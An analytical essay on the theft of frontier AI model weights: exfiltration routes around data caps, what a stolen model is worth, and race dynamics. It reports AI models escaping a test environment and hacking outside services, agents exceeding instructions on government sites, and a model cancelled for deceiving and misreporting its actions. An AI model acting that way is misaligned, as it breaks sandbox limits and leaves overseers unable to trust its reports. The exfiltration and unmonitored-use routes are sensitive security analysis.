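A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since two terabytes fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. Greenblatt also mentions drilling through the walls and hiding a small robot in the data centre during construction. He still thinks forcing a thief to attempt physical theft would be a big win. RAND would ban phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines at SL4, and have guards and electronic systems watch every entrance.

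The developer also has to move full copies of the weights, for instance when it opens a new data centre. A cap that took years to let them through would make this impossible, so it needs an exception. RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. A spy among them, or a hacker who could forge the approvals, might get the whole file out at full speed.

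Each additional data centre that holds the model also gives an attacker another route for copying it out. If ten sites each hold the model and each can send a gigabyte a day, an attacker inside all ten can take a different tenth from each. Copying the model then takes 200 days instead of 2,000, or less than two weeks with 16-fold compression. The developer therefore has to count the traffic from all its sites together.

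Finally, an attacker may not need to take the weights. A hacker who controls the developer's machines can run the model there, without its usual monitoring, and send out only the answers. One gigabyte holds more than 150 million words of plain text, so a cap on outgoing data would barely limit this. Greenblatt considers it much less harmful than a full theft, though still a serious problem. The hacker has to keep using the developer's chips, which may expose the intrusion and end it, as happened to the contractors who used Mythos Preview.

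## What does a thief gain from a model that is already months old?

Copying a two-terabyte model under a limit of one gigabyte a day takes 125 days, even after 16-fold compression. Whether those four months matter depends on when the thief could have had an equally good model without stealing one.

Suppose a rival would match the model by its own efforts L months after the developer completed it. It steals the weights when the model is A months old. It then needs S months to put them to use, because it has to set aside chips, get the software working and repair any damage from compression. The theft gives the rival the model earlier by

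gain = L − A − S

months, or by nothing if the result is negative.

### One theft

Suppose a rival is eight months behind and needs one month to get a stolen model running. If it steals the model when the model is one month old, it can start using it in month two instead of waiting until month eight for its own comparable model, a gain of six months. If it steals the model at seven months, it gains nothing, because its own model is ready by the time the stolen one is running.

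| Age of the model when stolen | Gain if the rival is 8 months behind | Gain if the rival is 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 1 month |
| 2 months | 5 months | 0 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 0 |
| 7 months | 0 | 0 |

Each day of delay reduces what the rival eight months behind can gain, and a 125-day copying time cuts that gain from seven months to just under three. The rival three months behind can gain at most two months, so security can't take away more than that. Half the delay would have had the same effect on this second rival.

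Late thefts are more attractive than they appear in the table because neither side knows L in advance. Suppose L is equally likely to be 4 or 12, and the thief steals a seven-month-old model. If L is 12, the thief gains four months. If L is 4, it loses only what it spent on the operation. The average gain is two months, even though the theft would look pointless if judged by the average L of 8.

### Taking one model after another

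An intruder who stays in the network and copies every new model is always A + S months behind. If A and S are both one month, a rival that would otherwise trail by eight months trails by two for as long as the access lasts.

Suppose the defenders remove the thief after each theft, and the thief needs six months to get back in. If the developer completes a model every two months, the thief gets only one model in three.

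| Months since the developer completed model 1 | Developer's newest model | Thief who takes every model | Thief who takes one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Model 2 | Model 1 (2 months behind) | Model 1 (2 months behind) |
| 4 to 6 | Model 3 | Model 2 (2 months behind) | Model 1 (4 months behind) |
| 6 to 8 | Model 4 | Model 3 (2 months behind) | Model 1 (6 months behind) |
| 8 to 10 | Model 5 | Model 4 (2 months behind) | Model 4 (2 months behind) |

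Throwing the intruder out doubles the average lag from two months to four. That is still much better for the thief than eight.

How much the thief gains depends heavily on what they spend the six months doing. A patient thief can start breaking in before the model exists and still get a fresh one. But copying has to wait until the model is finished, so each month of copying makes the stolen model a month older. If copying took all six months, the thief would have the model running in month seven and gain only one month.

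Slow copying also forces the thief to choose which model to copy. Suppose a better model appears after two months, when a third of the file has been copied. If the thief carries on, they end up with an old model. If they start again each time this happens, they never finish. Splitting the allowance between the two models slows both copies.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Nobody can observe L directly, so most estimates compare the dates on which different models reached the same test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the shortest estimates. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93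 days behind.

The lag grew by a day each day for 29 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. It also depends on the starting point. Moonshot's customers could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when it was only 52 days behind. Since anyone can download Kimi's weights, even a state without an AI industry is now only about three months behind on this measure, if it has the chips to run them.

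Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that October estimate. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

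Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States had only a six- to nine-month lead over China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports his estimate alongside a Stanford study suggesting that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality.

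The formula gives very different results for these lags. The gains below are for a thief who needs one month to put the model to use.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Gain from a theft at 1 month | Gain from a theft at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months | 1 month | 0 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months | 2 months | 0 |
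| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months | 2–5 months | 0–2 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months | 4–5 months | 1–2 months |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | The United States and China | 6–9 months | 4–7 months | 1–4 months |

The estimates based on test scores measure time from a model's release, so the model's age at theft must be measured from release too. A model stolen two months before release therefore has an age of minus two months, which adds two months to the thief's gain.

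Converting scores into months is less exact than the table makes it look. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was 95 days behind on the index that Raschka uses. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July, a level that a closed model had first reached 133 days earlier. Epoch also gives a range of 154.7 to 159.7 for K3's true score. Closed models had passed the bottom of that range 217 days before K3's release and the top 84 days before, so K3's lag could have been anything from under three months to about seven. Epoch's average gap is also inexact, because Epoch gives it as both four months and eight points, and eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace.

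The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably come closer to the real lag. These figures have probably changed since then.

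Kimi K3 lags much further behind the leading American models in some abilities than in others. The Decoder reports that it trailed them by a wide margin on offensive hacking in a joint British and American evaluation. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to results quoted below the blog post *Distilling The Moat* (2026).

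Public models also don't show everything a company has. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. But Chinese companies may have better private models too, as the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Axios. Moonshot, for one, deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A state that downloads Kimi gets the weakened version, but Beijing could perhaps ask Moonshot for the original. China may therefore be less far behind in hacking than the open-weight figures suggest.

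### A new record every two months

The example of one model every two months is close to the real pace. Thirteen models set new records on Epoch AI's index between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, or one every 53 days on average. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, also averaging 53 days between versions, so a thief with access to OpenAI alone would have seen new models about as often.

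Even more models came out in the autumn. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) contrasts these releases with a period of more than two months in which Chinese companies released little that attracted notice, until K3.1 Pro appeared.

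Many of these releases were small improvements. The record on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. A theft that gains six months is therefore worth about seven points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A theft that gains one month is worth just over one point. Epoch's range for Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, so a one-month gain would be too small to detect.

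Progress is also uneven, so a model's age in months is only a rough guide to how outdated it is. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten it by the middle of August. A thief who stole it two months after its release would still have had the highest-scoring released model. On 9 November, however, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with a score of 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A thief running a stolen GPT-6 Astra would have gone overnight from level with the best released model to the equivalent of four months behind.

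### Is a short delay decisive, or are the weights worth little?

People draw opposite conclusions from this pace. On one view, fast turnover makes even a short delay decisive. If new models come out every two months, a state that needs four months to copy one will finish two models behind. It may have used up an insider and several zero-days to get a model that is no longer its target's best.

Another view is that a state has little reason to steal frontier weights when it can soon download something nearly as good. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state like Russia couldn't sell public access to a stolen model at a profit, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was still unreleased, OpenAI could respond by releasing it. The thief might find another state willing to pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts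 they would be worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

Banerjee calls the post hasty, but its reasoning fits the formula. If the lag is three months, a buyer who gets the weights one month after release and needs another month to set them up is paying for a one-month head start. *Distilling The Moat* is even more pessimistic about the developers' position and predicts that closed models will stay ahead by a shrinking margin, mainly because competitors can use distillation.

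The newsletter Interconnects argues instead that even a small lead is valuable, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 fits this pattern. SemiAnalysis found that it had roughly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, but by then OpenAI had already moved on to its first reasoning models.

Prices suggest that some customers agree with Interconnects. Willison reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as K3.1 Pro, although one widely used index scored it only three points higher, 58 to 55. Companies that pay the difference evidently think a slightly better model is worth a lot more. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial by Epoch in which open-weight models struggled even with well-defined office tasks that the best closed models handled fairly well. K3.1 Pro was released too late to be included.

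For hacking, Banerjee's argument is stronger than the six- to seven-month lag suggests. In tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers couldn't get the same result against Chrome. A spy agency can download GLM-5.3 for free, so a stolen frontier model is worth only what it can do beyond GLM-5.3, which might be attacking harder targets like Chrome.

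The two sides mostly agree about how many months are at stake but disagree about what each month is worth, which the formula doesn't measure. If a month of access to the best model is worth little, a developer loses little from a theft and gains little by delaying one, but if it is worth a great deal, even the one or two months at stake with a three-month lag could justify expensive security.

### Why a second theft might not pay

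In AI 2027, China steals one model, Agent-2. It is about six months behind at the time of the theft, and two or three months behind for the rest of 2027. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and calls the decision to include only one theft a toss-up. It chose one partly because the company and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare. It also judged that, with China so close behind, a second theft would not be worth the extra effort and time.

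The formula supports them as long as the new defences work. If China is three months behind and the limit on outgoing data makes copying take more than three months, it gains nothing. But if China compresses the weights 16-fold and finishes in six days, as the scenario's limit would allow, it gains almost two months. Each theft is also a large share of the total, because the scenario has only three main models before security becomes very good in December 2027.

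Banerjee also thinks developers would tighten security after a theft, so a state might have only "one chance". That would give the state a reason to wait for a more valuable model. But Banerjee adds that security is hard and attackers may well get many chances.

### Stolen models that speed up research

The formula assumes that the benefit ends once the rival has an equally good model of its own. But a stolen model that can do AI research can help the thief build better models, and the thief keeps that progress after it stops using the stolen one. So in AI 2027, China doesn't fall back to six months behind when Agent-2 becomes outdated.

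Suppose a stolen model multiplies the speed of the thief's research by m during the months it gains from the theft. In those months the thief does m times as much research as it otherwise would have. Its lasting benefit, measured in months of research at its old speed, is

lasting gain = (m − 1) × (L − A − S)

| Research speed with the stolen model | Lasting gain from 1 month's head start | Lasting gain from 6 months' head start |
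|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 15 days | 3 months |
| 2 times | 1 month | 6 months |
| 5 times | 4 months | 2 years |

m is measured against the thief's own best model, which may already be speeding up the thief's research. If the stolen model doubles the speed of research but the thief's own model already makes it 1.6 times as fast, m is only 1.25. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a thief short of chips will gain less from the stolen model.

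Banerjee makes an exception for a model that speeds up AI research, and gives the example of a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally to do AI research five times as fast. A rival that stole it could speed up its own research just as much, which Banerjee thinks would make it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. If the rival had no such model of its own, one month of use would put it four months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A rival only three months behind would gain almost nothing from an ordinary theft, but it would have a good reason to steal this model.

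Such a model would also make L longer. If the developer's research runs at five times the rival's speed, three months of the developer's work would take the rival 15 months. The short lags of 2026 therefore depend on leaders and followers doing research at fairly similar speeds. Dean says that an advantage in speeding up research can compound, because it produces better models that speed up research further, and uses this to help explain why AI companies would tighten security in 2026.

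Delaying a theft is worth more when the stolen model is more valuable. If the model lets the thief progress at m times the normal speed, then for each month of delay the thief loses a month's head start and also m − 1 months of lasting progress. That additional loss is three days at 1.1 times the normal speed and four months at five times.

There is no good public measurement of m, but the 2026 evidence suggests that it was well below five for the models a thief could have taken by the autumn. In the Epoch trial, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own research, with one attempt each and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but none reliably met Epoch's standards. The best models were good at coding and data analysis and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

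That trial tested whether models could replace researchers, but a model can speed researchers up a lot without replacing them. AI companies seem to think their models do speed up their work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Spending shows how much a company uses its models, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up its research.

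Epoch's index gives a more direct hint. Its record score rose roughly in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. If AI had been making research several times faster by the end of that period, the line would probably have curved upwards, unless further progress was also becoming much harder. Fable 5.2 may be the first sign of a curve. It scored 174, while the trend predicted about 168 for early November, with a 95% chance that the next record would fall below about 174. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but they treat the score as a single data point.

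If a stolen model made a rival's research 1.3 times as fast, and the rival used it for four months before catching up, the lasting gain would be a little over a month. That is a useful addition to the four months, but not enough to put the rival in the lead. The simple formula is therefore probably roughly right for a theft in 2026.

It could soon be badly wrong, and a developer can't wait to find out before improving its security. In Dean's forecast, even a top-priority government effort takes about 12 months to raise a company from SL3 to SL5. A developer that starts now has to plan for the models a thief could take in late 2027, and for how much those models will speed up research.

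## What is a few months' lead good for, and can guarding it make a race worse?

A theft that gives a rival its next model six months early shortens the owner's lead by six months. Supporters of strong security think the owner could use that time to make AI safer, bargain with other countries, gain a military edge, or repair its own side's software before anyone attacks it. Critics doubt that a leader would use the time so wisely, and some think protecting a lead makes everyone race harder.

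### A margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead as a safety margin in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better successors until one far surpasses people at almost everything, which he calls "superintelligence". He thinks a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave no margin.

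He gives three examples of how a country might use the lead. Its developers could take an extra six months for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If the new systems invented a weapon of mass destruction, the country could use them to develop defences against it. Its leaders would also have time to make decisions while the technology was changing very fast.

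A six-month pause would, by most estimates from 2026, use up all or nearly all of the American lead. A developer also can't safely pause for as long as its average estimated lead, because the actual lead may be shorter. The Effective Altruism Forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* notes that a follower who is not far behind could catch up with some luck. If a rival is equally likely to be 4 or 12 months behind, a developer that stops for six months has an even chance of losing its lead.

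Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could use it to start its own, and might skip safety precautions because even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be decisive in a war. The United States would then have to hurry too, and would run much greater risks even if it finished first. By contrast, he thought stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much.

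### Bargaining, weapons and repairs

In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. With that lead, if an American company released a much better model in 2028, China would not have a similar one until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks democracies could use that time to set rules for advanced AI. In a close race, it expects companies on both sides to release models without careful testing, and governments to avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind.

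Anthropic also points to weaker safety practices in China. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American developers reach dangerous abilities first, but they aren't evidence that a longer lead would make those developers more careful.

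Anthropic expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage, because it would have more to offer and more leverage. But a country that is far behind may refuse any agreement that would keep it there. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump met President Xi in September 2026 and agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The American lead at the time was probably well under a year, so a modest agreement doesn't seem to require the lead that Anthropic wants, though a harder one, such as a limit on training, might.

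The military argument depends on how quickly an army can put a new model to use. Anthropic thinks a government could start using a new ability in autonomous targeting or finding software flaws within weeks. This is more plausible for hacking, which can run on existing computers, than for weapons that need testing and new equipment. After Mythos Preview, one Chinese analyst compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side mounted a Gatling gun. If a Chinese company had built a similar model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before American defenders had anything like it.

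Being first also lets a developer help defenders before attackers catch up, as Anthropic did when it gave Firefox's developers early access to Mythos Preview. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the same idea to dangerous open-weight models. If the best closed models are safe and about six months ahead, people can use them to identify and prepare for the danger before open-weight models catch up.

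Fixing software vulnerabilities is the best-supported use of a short lead, because it has already happened and doesn't require the developer to slow down. How much it achieves depends on how quickly users install the fixes. Six months is plenty for a phone or browser that updates itself, but not for network equipment that businesses may leave unpatched for years.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its argument, because its three main recommendations (tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and support for American AI exports) would all help it against cheaper Chinese competitors. That is a reason to ask for independent evidence that 12 months would be much better than six, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The recommendations don't deal directly with the theft of weights, although one theft could cancel much of the lead they are meant to secure.

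### Seventeen months or five

A discussion started by tlevin on the online forum LessWrong includes a worked example of what a theft could do to a safety margin. Country X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, X can use it to train a better model in four months, then use the better model to build a superintelligence in another four. Country Y has also obtained the first model, but has only a fifth of X's computing power, so each step should take it five times as long, or 20 months.

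On those averages, X needs 8 months to build a superintelligence and Y needs 40, but X doesn't know how fast Y will be. X's 80% range for Y is 5 to 80 months, and a cautious government has to plan for the low end. In that case Y might have a superintelligence in about 5 months, before X does, so X risks losing if it slows down for safety.

Without the stolen weights, Y would need about 18 months to build its own equivalent of the first model, or 12 at the low end. Using the low estimate, X can count on 12 + 5 = 17 months. Since X needs 8 months at full speed, it could devote 53% of its computing power to safety and still finish within 17 months. It would also have an extra year to negotiate with Y and find ways for each side to check the other's promises.

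The result depends on four main assumptions:

- Y has a fifth of X's computing power, and training takes five times as long with a fifth of the power.
- Each step takes X about four months at full speed.
- Y would need at least 12 months to match the first model without stealing it.
- X plans for the fastest progress that Y could plausibly make.

The arithmetic also contains a slip, because the range of 5 to 80 months covers only one of Y's two steps. If both steps went as fast as X fears, Y would need 10 months, which makes the totals 10 and 22. The table shows this correction, then three other changes, each made separately to the original example.

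| Change to the example | X can count on, after a theft | X can count on, without a theft | Computing power X can spare for safety, without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 17 months | 53% |
| Count both of Y's steps | 10 months | 22 months | 64% |
| Y has half of X's computing power | 2 months | 14 months | 43% |
| Each step takes X 8 months | 5 months | 17 months | 6% |
| Y could match the first model in 4 months | 5 months | 9 months | 11% |

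The theft loses X 12 months of lead in every row except the last, where it loses 4. The loss equals the time Y would have needed to match the first model on its own, which the previous section called the lag. With a lag typical of 2026, preventing the theft would leave X little time for safety work. A lag of 12 months or more is plausible only if X's research has already sped up a great deal, or if Y is short of chips.

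The example also shows what a delay could achieve if security eventually fails. If Y steals the model D months after X completes it, X can count on D + 5 months, up to the maximum of 17. A three-month delay gives X 8 months, just enough to finish at full speed. A six-month delay gives it 11 months, so it could use 27% of its computing power for safety.

X gets this benefit only if it trusts its defences. A state may steal a model without anyone noticing, so a cautious government that doubts its security will plan for 5 months and take the same risks as if Y had the weights, even if no theft has happened. Good monitoring therefore adds to the margin as well as the defence, because it gives X better grounds for believing the weights are still safe.

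### Could security speed up the race?

tlevin had argued that a model able to accelerate research dramatically calls for two things, transparency and security. Another commenter, habryka, doubted that securing the weights would calm a race and thought it might make one worse.

habryka's main argument is about uncertainty. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, both will invest more as a precaution. Each then notices the other's extra spending, becomes more worried, and spends more again. They could avoid this if each could examine the other's best model, much as two nuclear powers can relax a little if each can count the other's warheads. A spy agency that can copy a rival's weights can make this check, but good security would prevent it. habryka therefore guessed that the most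 stable arrangement would be one in which the major powers could access each other's models.

The other argument is that strong security makes winning a race worth more, because the winner keeps its advantage. A developer gains little by rushing to build a model first if a rival can copy it almost at once. habryka thought this mattered less than the uncertainty, and was not confident about security's overall effect on a race.

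*Hot Take*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument about the prize by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much money or power by training one. Only a rich group that wanted everyone to have advanced AI would pay to train one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. Each improvement in security moves the world a little closer to the second extreme. It also makes second place worse, because the loser can no longer catch up by stealing the winner's model.

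The months of lead that Aschenbrenner treats as a safety margin are also the prize in this argument. In the LessWrong example, keeping the weights secure gives X up to 12 more months ahead of Y. X might use those months for safety once it is in front, or it might take more risks beforehand to win them.

*Hot Take* also points out evidence against its own argument that weak security discourages investment. Investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in a single funding round, when several governments could probably have stolen whatever it built. This may be partly because AI companies earn money by serving customers, and a thief with a copy of the weights can't easily take those customers away. Companies have since invested far more, even though their security probably can't stop a leading state. Better security would therefore probably add little to commercial investment. It could matter more to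 a government that wants AI for military power, but the funding figures don't show whether it would.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. A commenter in the LessWrong thread replied that a country that checks a rival's model by stealing it also gains the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't add to its own. A model that can do research also helps to build a better model, while warheads do little to help build more warheads. A country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from another thousand, but a country that stole a powerful model and then held back could still lose badly to one that kept going. habryka accepted that letting more countries use the best models for AI research would be very dangerous, and called this an important argument against letting the weights spread.

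Countries might also be able to check each other's progress without stealing anything. One commenter suggested giving every side limited access to the others' models through an interface. habryka answered that a rival could offer an older or deliberately weakened model and nobody could tell. The commenter still thought that adequate checks were possible with considerable effort, and that spies might provide them by default.

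Spies could do this even where they couldn't copy the weights. To report how capable a model is, a spy needs to send home only a page of test results, which would fit easily under a limit on outgoing data that made copying the weights take months. Partial security can therefore protect the weights while leaving a rival fairly well informed. An isolated network with closely monitored staff would cut off more of this information. tlevin's other requirement, transparency, would replace some of it, because the public would know that such a model existed and outside experts could test it.

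But accurate information calms a race only if it is reassuring. In habryka's example, the two sides are equal, so each learns that its fears were exaggerated. If one side is a year ahead, an inspection confirms the other's fears. The trailing country might then give up, but it might also race harder or try to sabotage the leader.

### When strong security arrives

Another commenter objected to habryka's question, arguing that the real choice is when developers get extreme security, not whether they do. Suppose a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, mainly to make money. It protects the model poorly, but the risk of theft doesn't deter it from building. China steals the model at once, and the US government then takes over security. Later models are safe from theft, but China can already do research much faster, so the United States has to race towards far more powerful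 systems to stay ahead.

In this case the strong defences come too late to stop the rival from getting the model that speeds up its research, and afterwards they keep each side from seeing what the other has. If they had been ready before the theft, the United States would have had a larger lead, a better negotiating position, and probably more time before anyone built a superintelligence.

Leaving security until late could still have one advantage, since the developer would have to pause its research to install it. The commenter doubted that developers would pause in practice, especially if AI was advancing quickly. The pause might also come too early, since it would be more useful once the developer had a very powerful model to study and to help with safety research. Aschenbrenner similarly warns that an unprepared developer would have to choose between continuing with weights that China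 could steal and waiting for better security while its lead ran out.

habryka questioned whether extreme security would arrive at all. Like jbash, he thought it would be extraordinarily hard to keep a state away from weights that people were using, especially if thousands of them needed access.

If habryka is right about that, his worry about racing becomes less serious. Defences that only delay a theft can't give the winner a permanent monopoly or keep a rival uninformed for long. A six-month delay extends the winner's advantage by at most six months and gives the leader at most six more months for safety work. Both effects are small if a rival could soon match the model anyway, and larger if the model greatly speeds up research. Which effect matters more then depends mostly on how leaders use the extra time.

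### How OpenAI spent its time in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work for safety reasons several times in 2026, which is some evidence of how a leading company behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on hard problems for long periods. When staff began using it, they found new kinds of failure that the company's usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used those failures to design new tests and improve its training.

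The next interruption was larger. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also slowed down because of early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's policy required a pause at that level.

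OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and expand its monitoring. Under the new rules, staff who receive an alert must stop the training run if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. When OpenAI announced the measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and error, were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

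The delay to Astra was short. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) was already describing the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 11 September, little more than three weeks after OpenAI announced the measures. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) notes that two more models, Sol and Luna, followed that month, and calls OpenAI's pace of releases "breakneck".

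On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. Condon reports that the company said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra outright. It had planned to launch the model in October, but the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety head, told reporters that it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came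 out in November, so the cancellation delayed the next Astra model by roughly a month.

The new monitoring may cause a longer delay than the pauses. OpenAI expects it to add an average of 20% to the computing power that some parts of training need. If it applied to all training, and computing power were the only limit on progress, OpenAI would need 12 months to do what used to take 10. The actual delay is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the work. Still, a permanent slowdown like this is better evidence that a company is using its lead for safety than a short pause after an embarrassing incident would be.

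So a leading company will give up some weeks for safety. That is far less than the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind, or the 53% of computing power in the LessWrong example. OpenAI's stated reasons also concerned its own models rather than a comfortable lead over China. Staff may have influenced the decision to pause, too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

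A company may feel unable to slow down even when its country is well ahead. OpenAI's nearest competitors are American, and keeping weights from China does not lengthen its lead over Anthropic. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that neither company was stopping and that both were moving toward stock market listings. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival developers would join, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult.

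A government could make all its AI companies slow down together. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer. But in September Trump ruled out a general slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. He treated the lead as something to preserve rather than as time to use for safety.

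## Why might a model need most protection before its release?

A stolen model is worth most to a rival between the end of its training and its public release, when it is newest. During this time the developer tests the model, tries to correct its faults and prepares the servers that will run it. Until the release, outsiders can't send the model questions, so a rival can't use distillation (training its own model on the answers) to copy some of its abilities. The rival has to steal the model or find someone with access to it.

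Delaying a theft therefore has a definite value before the model's release, because each week of delay gives the thief one week less with the model, and nothing the thief can buy or download makes up for that week.

Secrecy also leaves defenders unprepared. A bank can't prepare for an ability it has never heard of, so someone who steals a model with that ability may be able to use it before anyone has defenses against it.

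### Why unreleased models attract thieves

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief in the first half of 2025, argues that the greatest risk to the United States is the theft of "internal models". These include products still in testing and specialised models that help with AI research and may never go on sale. The article cites estimates that China was then 7 to 10 months behind. With a stolen internal model, Chinese hackers could look for zero-days, and Chinese companies could train smaller, cheaper models on its answers, which would partly make up for their shortage of chips. An intruder might also sabotage an unreleased model by training a hidden behaviour into it, which would reach customers when the model was released.

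The Cipher Brief article warns that hackers who have broken into an AI company could learn of a new ability before American national security officials do, and could know more about the company's best models. It therefore recommends that the government talk to developers about their internal models, warn them of attempts to steal the models, and publish guidance on protecting them.

Banerjee agrees that some unreleased models are worth stealing, but thinks one that doesn't speed up AI research may be a less valuable target. This view seems too narrow, because research isn't the only use that depends on being early. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to a spy before anyone has fixed them, even if it doesn't help the spy's country build its next model.

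### Fifteen weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

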